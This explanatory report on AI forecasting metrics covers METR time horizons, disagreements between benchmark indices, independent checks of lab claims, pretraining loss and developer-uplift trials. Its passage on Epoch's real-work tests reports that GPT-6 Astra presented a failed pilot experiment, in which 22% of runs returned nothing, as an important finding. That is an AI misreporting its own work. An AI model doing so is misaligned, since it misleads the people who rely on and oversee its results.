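A model's measured time horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed at tasks of less than 15 minutes, and when METR changed all those failures to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under a logistic curve, failure at a very easy task is almost impossible unless the whole curve is shallow, and a shallow curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Without the easy failures, the curve could drop more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter length.

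The curve would be different if a model had the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, which is the idea behind *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The model's success rate would then halve each time the task got longer by one horizon. The invented model with a two-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 39 minutes instead of 21. People who need reliable AI therefore have more reason to be cautious about the 80% figures than the 50% ones.

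*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) is the most thorough statistical criticism. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models using a flexible curve, without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

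Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their result suggests that some of the rise after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, took relatively little improvement in ability. It can't explain the growth since early 2025, because the best models had by then passed the range where gains were easy. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling about every 113 days.

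METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop comes from the five remaining RE-Bench tasks. To check for contamination, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them, and Anthropic said it hadn't. METR believes the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 does well at similar tasks elsewhere. METR published both figures, so a reader who distrusts Anthropic can use the 7-hour one, which excludes the public tasks.

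### Extending the line

Forecasters use the graph mainly for what it implies about future models. METR prefers an exponential curve because a straight line and a hyperbola fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse, and because it has seen no sign of the growth levelling off. Kwa stands by a simple extrapolation that reaches a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

He is much more doubtful about what people build on it. He agrees that growth should eventually become faster than exponential, but there is little data on how sharply the trend will curve upward. He notes that changing this setting alone in the *AI Futures Model* can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. He also isn't sure what a horizon of several years would mean, because most human projects of that length involve other people, and none of METR's tasks did when he wrote.

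Kwa considers the slope of the trend more important than any model's exact horizon. That is true for distant milestones, but a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is now close enough that the current level matters just as much. The table starts from the estimate for Mythos Preview and its 95% limits, and shows how many months after that model's April 2026 announcement the horizon would reach 167 hours.

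| Horizon in April 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 13 | 18 | 28 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| 55 hours | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The choice of doubling time changes the date by 12 months if the starting horizon is 16 hours, and the choice of starting horizon changes it by 11 months if the doubling time is 131 days. The November estimate of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra suggests that 55 hours was too high for April. Most of the other dates are at least two years earlier than Kwa's 2030 because the measured horizon is already well above the old seven-month trend.

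### Why both sides cite the graph

Nguyen and Fithian credit the graph with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. People who expect slower progress also use it, partly because they compare it with different expectations.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt calculated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by then was a real possibility, so he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but that there had been no very large jump. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she concluded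 that her guess had been much too conservative, although she didn't take the exact number literally.

Other readers disagree about what success on checkable tasks implies. Soon after the original study, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails if AI could do most tasks that take an hour. Witkin thinks the graph should persuade only someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to affect society more slowly than many forecasters do, welcomed METR's new judgement tasks and wasn't surprised that models did badly at them. Someone who expects fast progress can accept the same result and still argue that automating the checkable parts of AI research would be enough to speed up the rest.

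Because METR publishes its data, Reich, Nguyen and Fithian could check its calculations themselves, and they also found rapid growth in its results. Forecasters who argue about the graph today mostly disagree about whether ability on tasks with a clear right answer carries over to work without one, and about how long the present doubling time will last. Timing more people on more software tasks would narrow METR's intervals but wouldn't settle either question.

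## Why do indices that combine many tests disagree about the same models?

METR's time horizon comes from one collection of mostly software tasks. Other evaluators combine many tests into a single number. The combined number covers more kinds of ability, but the evaluator has to decide which tests to include, how much each should count, and what to do with a test once models get nearly everything right. Careful evaluators can make these choices differently, and so rank the same models differently.

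Indices disagreed in this way in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Most comparisons showed Fable 5.1 ahead by 66 to 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) points out that these scores came from an outdated version of the index, and that the models tied on the current one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead overall on Epoch AI's capability scale, the ECI, but behind on software.

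| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, outdated version | 66 | 61 |
| Intelligence Index, version current on 9 September | 53 | 53 |
| ECI | 164 | 166 |
| ECI for software engineering only | 167 | 164 |

### A weighted average whose tests keep changing

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for the nine tests in the current Intelligence Index (version 5.0.1). A test counts as private if Artificial Analysis or the test's creator withholds the questions or answers.

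| Category | Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce documents for simulated business projects | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change open-source code well enough for its maintainers to accept | Yes |
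| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete technical tasks from a command line | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Carry out research workflows from a command line | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer factual questions without guessing | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer very hard academic questions | No |

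In an example from Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model profiles, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. These scores average 26.05, and the model's official total is 26.0. AA-Briefcase results need an extra step because they are ratings from head-to-head comparisons, not percentages. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,800 counts as 65%. It then freezes that figure so later models can't change an older model's total.

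Version 4 of the index appeared in January 2026, and Artificial Analysis then replaced its tests in stages. Version 4.2, released on 4 September, added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which models' scores had nearly reached the maximum (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three days later, version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA and a new edition of Terminal-Bench. Version 5, released on 27 October, added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, revised three other tests and removed three more (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The share of the index that relies on private tests rose from 20% to 60% over these updates.

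No test carried over unchanged from the August index to version 5. Tests added in September or October carry 55% of the weight, and revised editions of older tests carry the other 45%. Artificial Analysis intended some of the revisions to make the index harder. It cut CritPt from 70 problems to 40 by removing the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solved the 30 removed problems, it would have scored 84% on the full set.

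### One scale for models and tests

Epoch doesn't choose weights for the ECI. It estimates how hard each test is from the scores, at the same time as it estimates how capable each model is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the slope, or how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

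Two of Epoch's 41 benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). The table applies the formula to four imaginary models, each 10 points more capable than the last, and also shows the plain average of the two scores.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% | 49% |
| 155 | 68% | 88% | 78% |
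| 165 | 83% | 98% | 91% |

The models improve by equal steps, but the average rises by 28 points, then 30, then 12. The last rise is smaller because ARC-AGI has no questions left that the best model can't answer, so a forecaster who saw only the average would wrongly think that progress had slowed.

Suppose an evaluator then replaces ARC-AGI with a harder test, on which the last two models score 4% and 26%. Solving the formula for those two scores gives the new test a difficulty of about 170 and a slope of about 0.21. If the next model scores 60% on it, its ECI is about 172, even if it never takes ARC-AGI. Epoch links all its models and benchmarks in this way at once. The swap lowers the 165-point model's plain average from 91% to 54%, although the model hasn't changed.

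Epoch needs models that have been given both old and new tests. It also needs scores away from the extremes, so it includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Under Epoch's assumptions about noise, a score of 98% determines a model's capability about 3.6 times less precisely than a score of 50%.

### What each index reveals about speed

Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index shouldn't go on the same graph, because they would make AI appear to have got worse between early June and October 2026. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) gives scores of 61.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 60.2 for GPT-5.5 on 7 June. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1, on which the same models scored 56 and 55. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63. The newer Opus 5.5 led version 5 in October with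 58.

A forecaster could correct for each break by subtracting the amount that existing models lost. This would have worked in June, when both models fell by slightly more than 5 points. It fails for the two versions that Le Recul compared, because Fable 5.1 lost 13 points and GPT-6 Astra lost 8. The change of tests also altered the gap between the models, so no single correction fits both.

The index is still useful for comparing models scored on the same version, which is what most of its readers want. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for tracking trends alongside version 5. Its *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate from item response theory, the branch of educational testing that Epoch took its formula from. Artificial Analysis and Epoch therefore now measure progress over time in much more similar ways, although they still use different sets of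 results.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, proposes using such a scale to forecast capabilities and to detect a sudden acceleration, which some people expect when AI starts to automate AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is therefore aimed directly at timeline forecasters. (Anthropic has its own version of the scale, the AECI, which includes its unreleased models.)

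But past ECI scores also change. Fable 5.1 scored 164 soon after GPT-6 Astra came out, and 166 by 23 October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied it. Under the relationship that the AI Futures Project fitted between ECI and revenue, two points correspond to a 36% difference in a company's annual revenue.

A more serious problem is that an evaluator can get the order of models right and still be badly wrong about how far apart they are on such scales. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated models' quality from benchmark scores in much the same way, and used the estimates to calculate how quickly the price of a given quality of AI was falling. Removing the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but moved the estimated rate of price decline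 by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.73. Timeline forecasts depend on these distances, even though the order is enough for choosing a chatbot.

### Testing as an ordinary customer

Whichever formula an evaluator uses, its scores mean little if the lab gives it a better model than customers get. Evaluators usually test a proprietary model by sending questions to the lab's servers from a registered account. A lab that recognised the account could answer with a stronger version or allow the model more computing time. This would mislead buyers as Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 did on LMArena, and it would be harder to notice because the public wouldn't see the answers.

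Artificial Analysis guards against this with a "mystery shopper" policy. It runs tests through accounts that the lab can't link to it, so that it receives the same service as anyone else, and can then compare the results with those from its known account. On a test with 1,000 questions, such as HLE-Diamond, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 percentage points, so a large deception would be detectable. The policy may also deter labs from trying, as the repeated measurements in Gujarat may have deterred auditors.

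The mystery-shopper policy doesn't fully hide the tests from labs. Artificial Analysis publishes many of its prompts, so a determined lab could look for their wording instead of the account name. The policy also can't cover a model that isn't on sale yet, and launch-day scores often depend on early access that the lab arranged. It also doesn't address a lab that gives every customer the same model but has trained it heavily on similar tests.

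### Real work at Epoch

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the output against a list of requirements that they would apply to a human colleague's work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

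GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 made mistakes that an automatic test could easily miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an average of 65% for OpenAI's model, 17 points behind Anthropic's. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They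 also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Both results come from Epoch, so evaluators' differing loyalties can't explain the gap. The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, most of them easy to score, and a model can make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics, where it was separately rated 170. Mathematical skill helps much less with planning a study or designing a clear chart.

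The 17 points are a rough estimate, though. The test has only 11 tasks, so a model that averaged 82% would lose about 7 points by failing one of them completely, and the grades depend on what Epoch's staff consider good work. This test also has the Intelligence Index's problem with trends. Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and a series of averages that leave out such tasks would understate progress.

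Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reached a different result from Epoch's. GDPx is a set of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covering 11 fields including chip design, law, biology and self-improving AI. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite doing badly at software engineering. The choice of fields explains at least part of the disagreement, because Epoch's tasks are those of a small research organisation.

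### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model explores unfamiliar interactive environments and works out what to do. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that standard setup. Anthropic's model was therefore about 9 points ahead under equal conditions, even though OpenAI could truthfully advertise a perfect score.

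The same issue came up in September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% for the earlier model. MindStudio, a software vendor, explains on its blog that the adapted setup carries the model's reasoning over from one step to the next. It argues that this is fair if OpenAI's products normally work that way, but that OpenAI's chart compared the result with scores from older models tested under less favourable conditions.

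Both scores are useful for forecasting. The adapted result is better evidence of whether current AI can do a kind of task at all, because a company that wanted the work done would adapt its software too. To compare two labs, a forecaster needs either the standard result for both or each lab's result with the best setup it can devise.

A model's score depends on its computing budget, so each index needs a rule for which budgets to count. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point range is far larger than the gap between the leading labs. Artificial Analysis lists each setting separately, whereas the ECI now uses each model's best result across settings, according to Aigazine. Using the best result shows what a model can do, but it favors labs whose models have been tested in more ways.

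A perfect score also fits poorly into the ECI's formula. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 70.3% would by itself place a model about 4 points above the test's difficulty, while a score of 100%, which Epoch treats as 99.9%, would place it 33 points above. The model's other scores would keep its estimate from rising that far, but a forecaster should be wary of any trend whose latest point relies on a test where models have reached the maximum score.

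### Are any of these differences signs of bias?

Most of these disagreements arose because evaluators chose different tests or settings, and they published those choices. In several cases, one evaluator produced both of the conflicting results. Bias would instead show up in, for example, changes that repeatedly helped a lab that paid the evaluator, or exceptions to the evaluator's own rules for one lab's models.

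Artificial Analysis's changes to its index didn't consistently favour OpenAI, though their timing could raise suspicion. The company said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. It then released version 4.2 the day after publishing its results for GPT-6 Astra, and by 9 September, Fable 5.1's lead had disappeared. But Fable 5.1 still came first in version 4.2, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led version 5 by a point.

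Indices could also disagree because some use AI judges, which may favour models from their own developer. AI models grade many of the answers in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and OpenAI's models are the only AI judges on four tests that make up 45% of the weight. If these judges favoured OpenAI's models, OpenAI should do especially well on those four tests. But when version 5 launched, it led none of them, and its two first places were on Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, which don't use an AI judge. This is evidence against a large preference, though a small one is still possible. On AA-Briefcase, where quality is more a matter of opinion, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three labs.

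Epoch has ties to labs as well. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI and that some of its researchers helped write it. Yet in October, Gemini 4 Argon ranked behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI on that index, and Epoch's hand grading was unflattering to OpenAI, one of its clients. Epoch also publishes the ECI's code, so anyone who suspects favouritism could rerun the calculation without the disputed benchmarks.

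### Picking the index that suits a view

A reader who wants a particular lab to be in front can usually find an index that ranks it first. Suppose two models are equally good and each of five unrelated indices ranks one above the other by chance. A supporter of either model then has a 97% chance of finding at least one index that ranks it higher. The true figure is lower because real indices share many tests, but supporters also have many more than five results to choose from, since indices have different versions, separate ratings by subject and results at several effort settings.

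The Intelligence Index shows how easily the choice of weights can change which model comes out ahead. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 46% to 42% on FrontierCode and lost by 59% to 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science. The two tests have equal weight, so the differences cancel out. Opus 5.5 would lead on this pair if coding counted for more, and GPT-6 Astra would if science did. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives alternative weights for fields such as law and finance, based on how often each ability appears in real work. Kan and colleagues reject this kind of weighting because they think a measure of frontier AI should concentrate on the fields where frontier AI will matter most.

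A new version of an index is less likely to reverse a large gap, but it can still change the gap's size a lot. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. (That model in version 5 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters had been promised but not yet released.) Someone who thinks Chinese labs have almost caught up could quote the older figure. The gap may have grown because the new tests cover subjects in which open-weight models are weaker. Training on public questions seems a less likely cause, because the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public.

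For timelines, the choice between broad indices and tests of real work matters more than the choice between labs. A forecaster who expects AI to automate research soon can cite the rising ECI, while one who doesn't can cite the fact that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Neither has to dispute the other's figures. Their disagreement would be easier to settle if, before the next models come out, each named the index they will follow and the score that would change their mind.

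## Do independent re-runs and replications confirm what labs report?

Outsiders have checked several of the most influential numbers that labs publish about themselves, sometimes by testing the model and sometimes only by analysing figures the lab had released. They have seldom caught a lab reporting a false number. More often, they found that the number applied to a different model, computing budget or kind of work from the one readers had in mind.

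### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had solved more than 2% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). OpenAI had paid for the test and had most of the answers, so many people waited for Epoch's own result. Epoch published it on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). In Epoch's test, the released o3 scored about 10%.

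The gap of 15 percentage points is too large to be chance, since it is about four standard errors for the number of problems involved. But the two runs used different problems, computing budgets and versions of o3.

Differences between the problem sets can explain only part of the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. OpenAI's 25.2% came from an edition with 180 problems, which means about 45 solved. Epoch used a later edition of 300 problems, of which it had made 10 public and kept 290 private, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). The released model solved 10% of the private problems, or 29. If the later edition kept all the old problems, and all 29 were among them, the model would still score only 16% on the old edition. Even if it could also solve all 10 public problems, and those were old ones too, it would score 22%.

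So most of the gap probably came from differences in the model and its computing budget. At the launch, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted in BusinessGhana). Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, for example to reason for longer or try a problem many times. OpenAI's December results also included a lower bound that matched Epoch's figure (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed, according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025). Nobody has published runs that vary the model and the budget separately, so we can't tell how many points each accounted for.

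Epoch's test neither confirmed nor refuted the December claim, because Epoch didn't run the December model at the December budget. The 25% figure may have been a good indication of what OpenAI could do internally, but it was off by a factor of 2.5 as a description of the coming product.

The error is smaller on the kind of scale Epoch uses for the ECI, where capability depends on the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale, the step from 2% to 10% is about 60% as large as the step from 2% to 25%, so the released o3 was still a big advance.

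### Mythos and hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different verdicts on the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

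To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks using a modified version of its ECI method. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The sceptics' scores were real, but some came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others came from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

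Epoch combined the scores, but it took them from leaderboards, papers and the labs' own reports. Much of the jump came from four benchmarks, one of which, SCONE-Bench, is Anthropic's. It contains 405 blockchain contracts that thieves had exploited, and the model's score of 100% relies on Anthropic's statement that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. A reader who distrusts Anthropic could exclude that benchmark and still have the other three.

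One of those three comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran its own tests on the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up, with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. Epoch had to leave this result out of its index because AISI hadn't published the average progress per attempt, so it adds some evidence for the jump. AISI's other results are already in the index, and treating them as separate confirmation would double-count them.

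The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker. Every test of this skill was already too easy, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and more searching finds more flaws even if the model is no better. The start-up AISLE said some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

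Curl, a heavily audited code library, offers a useful comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already run several other AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. A fairer test would give an old and a new model the same budget and code, but Anthropic's partners had no reason to run one while they were rushing to fix their software.

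### METR and OpenAI's pretraining loss

METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining was even less like a re-run. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a measurement for 13 of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the release would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

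The measurement covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. After the model reads the words "I really like", its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. The average over a whole text is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

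In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of 4 to 10.

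METR could check the slope but not the data points behind it. OpenAI chose which models to include and chose the text, which came from its own code. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they have neither the private code nor the models as they were before later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, worries that the sample of text was small, as OpenAI admits, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024, in how its models divide text into tokens. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, so later models would look worse than they were. That would flatten the early part of the curve and make the recent fall look more abrupt.

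The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the data but thinks the steep part of the curve is mostly OpenAI catching up rather than a sudden acceleration in research. gw says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model of about March 2026 as bringing together the results of two years of research. The loss fell by about 0.07 in the slow period and 0.12 in the fast one, or 0.19 over about four years. That averages about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the old rate but only a third of the new one. Extending the steep line assumes that OpenAI will maintain a pace it has so far kept up for nine months.

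Anthropic then released its own curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's explanation quite well. The two labs used different texts, though, so their curves can't go on the same graph.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index bends upward when OpenAI's loss bends downward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, which raises their scores on the capability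 indices but doesn't affect their loss. Until someone tests this, the loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weaker evidence that AI as a whole sped up.

### Do developers know how much AI helps them?

Forecasters use lab staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and METR ran the best experiment on whether such estimates are accurate. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

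The developers in METR's study thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, which would mean their tasks took 0.8 times as long. The tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic's staff survey gave an average uplift of 4. Dividing that by 1.5 gives 2.7, and with Kokotajlo's other numbers the date for an Automated Coder would move from September 2027 to early 2028. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to Anthropic's staff. They use the tools all day and may have learned to judge them better, but they also have more reason than METR's volunteers to be enthusiastic.

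METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Those who returned, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
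| New recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later figures correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, the METR estimates that the AI Futures Project considered. Both intervals are consistent with no effect, and METR regards the results as unreliable. By late 2025 many developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

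The missing tasks can make the measured time saving much too low. Suppose developers held back a fifth of their tasks, and AI would have halved the time for those while saving 4% on the rest. The trial would report a saving of 4% when the true figure was 13%. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made the hours they recorded for each task unreliable.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside writer TFD (2026) searched METR's published data for signs of larger gains. TFD estimated an average speedup of 6%, rising to 12% for tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially and 25% for the developer who gained most. So developers could tell to some extent which tasks AI would help with, but even those gains were far below the twofold or fourfold improvements that people report in surveys. Gains may have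 been larger on the tasks that developers kept out of the trial.

By July 2026, the self-reports ranged from about 2 in METR's own survey to about 4 at Anthropic. METR (2026) notes that both sources advise great caution. No newer trial is available for comparison, because the developers who matter most to the question are the least willing to work without AI.

### What eight times as much code implies

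Anthropic has also published a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa couldn't inspect the code, so he asked what the figure would imply if it were accurate. Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else that researchers do, such as thinking and planning experiments:

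research output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*),

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with anything else, research output rises by a factor of 8^*β*. Kwa takes *β* to be one half, which gives an uplift of 2.83.

This formula assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. Kwa varied this assumption and found it made surprisingly little difference.

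| How well code replaces other work (elasticity) | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well (2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

An eightfold rise in output requires AI to have made coding enormously faster if code is a poor substitute, because researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. A smaller speedup is enough if code is a good substitute, since they then spend more time on it. The effects nearly cancel out when output has risen about eightfold.

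The result is much more sensitive to *β*, which Kwa kept at one half after asking people what seemed reasonable. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the uplift falls to 2 (the cube root of 8), and if they spent less, it falls below 2.

The uplift estimate also depends on whether a line of code is as useful as it was before AI. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold rather than 8-fold, and a version of Kwa's model that separates routine code from important code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this, because output rose from 2.5 times the old level to 8 times in two quarters when AI was already writing most of the code. AI also makes it easy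 to write code that nobody would previously have bothered with. Some of Kwa's colleagues think these problems are serious enough to invalidate the conclusion. If the code were 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it were nearly useless, the real increase would be 2.7-fold and the uplift would be only 1.6.

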